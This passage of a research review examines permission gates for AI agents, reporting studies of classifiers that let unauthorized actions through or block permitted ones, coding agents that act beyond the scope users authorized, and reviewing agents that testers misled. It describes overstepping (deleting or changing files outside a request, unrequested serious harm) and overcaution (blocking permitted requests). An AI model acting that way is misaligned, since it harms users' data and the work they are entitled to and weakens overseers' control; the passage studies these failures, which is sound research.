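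Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested the same system on deliberately ambiguous instructions. They wrote 128 prompts for four kinds of maintenance work, such as cancelling old computing jobs, and placed authorized targets beside similar unauthorized ones. Across 253 actions, the system allowed 81.0% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 19.8% of the authorized ones. By design, it let some types of action through without review. Among the 160 actions that the classifier did evaluate, it allowed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorized ones.

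| Test | Missed overreach | Needless blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: real actions by its coding agent | 17% | 0.4% |
| Ji and colleagues: ambiguous instructions | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Trębacz and colleagues: synthetic overreach, and real requests that users had approved | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Anthropic: dangerous commands from the tester study | 11% | Not reported |

The 17% and 81% measurements can both be right, because Ji and colleagues chose near misses on purpose, while Anthropic collected mistakes from ordinary work. Open-set detectors likewise do well on unknowns that look different and poorly on lookalikes. In Ji and colleagues' test, misses fell from 88.1% to 74.7% when the targets were in high-impact settings, but needless blocks rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

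Other models also make both errors. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes AuthBench, in which models set an agent's permissions before it begins. Frontier models withheld access that the task needed and granted unnecessary access.

Automatic review reduces interruptions. In a sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, 720 would normally have required approval. The reviewing agent refused seven, and Codex stopped to ask a person about three. The model therefore made nearly all the decisions that the proposal would give to the principal. Trębacz and colleagues warn that automatic review does not guarantee security and that testers sometimes misled the reviewing agent.

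### Unauthorized actions when instructions leave a gap

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, measured how often agents exceed their authority when nobody is attacking them. In one of their 500 scenarios, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains rubbish, project files and the only copy of some passwords. A careful agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. The researchers ran four coding agents with several models. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent did something outside the intended scope, for the three models that all four agents used.

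| Agent | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

OpenHands asks before continuing, while the other three agents ran in more permissive modes without a permission classifier. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in one agent and 1.1% in another, so the software around the model mattered more than the choice of model. Asking did not obviously reduce the work done, since OpenHands completed the most tasks, although its figures exclude runs that timed out.

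A person rechecked 50 runs and found that the automatic scoring had missed no overreach. However, about a quarter of the runs it had flagged contained none, and these errors all occurred in one type of scenario. The true rates of overreach may therefore be somewhat lower.

Qu and colleagues also gave Claude Code 76 scenarios twice, once with a paragraph stating what the user had authorized and once without it. Without the paragraph, the agents more often acted as though an unstated limit did not exist. The rate of overreach rose from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6. In the larger set of scenarios, which also varied the wording and the files, the effect with GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 points, so 17 points is probably near the upper end.

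This is indirect evidence about asking questions, because the test counts out-of-scope actions, not questions. Tests of written policies can also penalize caution. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* found that existing benchmarks accept only one answer when the policy supports several, so they can mark a defensible decision wrong.

Anthropic compared real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for risky work, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference.

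### What an agent can take from open-set recognition

The explicit answer "unknown" carries over well to choosing actions, especially if the agent gives a reason. Under CHAP, an agent that abstains states whether it lacks evidence, has found conflicting policies or has reached the limit of its authority. The system records this and refers the case to a suitable person. Missing evidence may require only another document, while a limit of authority requires a decision.

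Jing and colleagues show how recording only that a system blocked a request can mislead. They asked a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to review requests and report its findings in a structured format. It let through none of the 80 forbidden requests, but in 58 of those cases the software could not read its answer. It also let through only 10 of the 80 permitted requests. Forcing the output into a readable format raised that to 71, and the model still let through no forbidden requests. A count of blocked forbidden requests would therefore be the same for both versions.

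Bounded acceptance carries over when the bounds apply to things the principal cares about. The $2,000 monthly cap limits how much the agent can spend no matter how badly it judges individual invoices, whereas a radius in feature space guarantees no such limit.

An agent can also use a recorded procedure for additions, like the one in Oswal and Cadeddu's catalogue, as long as the principal makes them. Recording the principal's reason is better than recording just another approved example. If the company replies that layout does not matter, the agent can apply that to every later change of layout, whereas storing the $460 invoice as a new point would cover only similar layouts.

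A request's distance from past cases does not show whether it is permitted. An unusual invoice could be fraudulent, so its unfamiliarity may be a reason to ask, but a familiar appearance is no reason to pay. Even a detector used only to add referrals can flag many permitted requests. When Jing and colleagues had Safeguard check every request that Qwen3.5-27B had approved, it removed the one wrong approval but also rejected 171 permitted requests.

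Guarantees in feature space do not carry over either because, as with images, they do not limit how many unauthorized cases fall inside the accepted region. If the printing firm had sent one $480 invoice before the sale and another after it, both would lie at (4.8, 0), so any radius would accept both or refer both.
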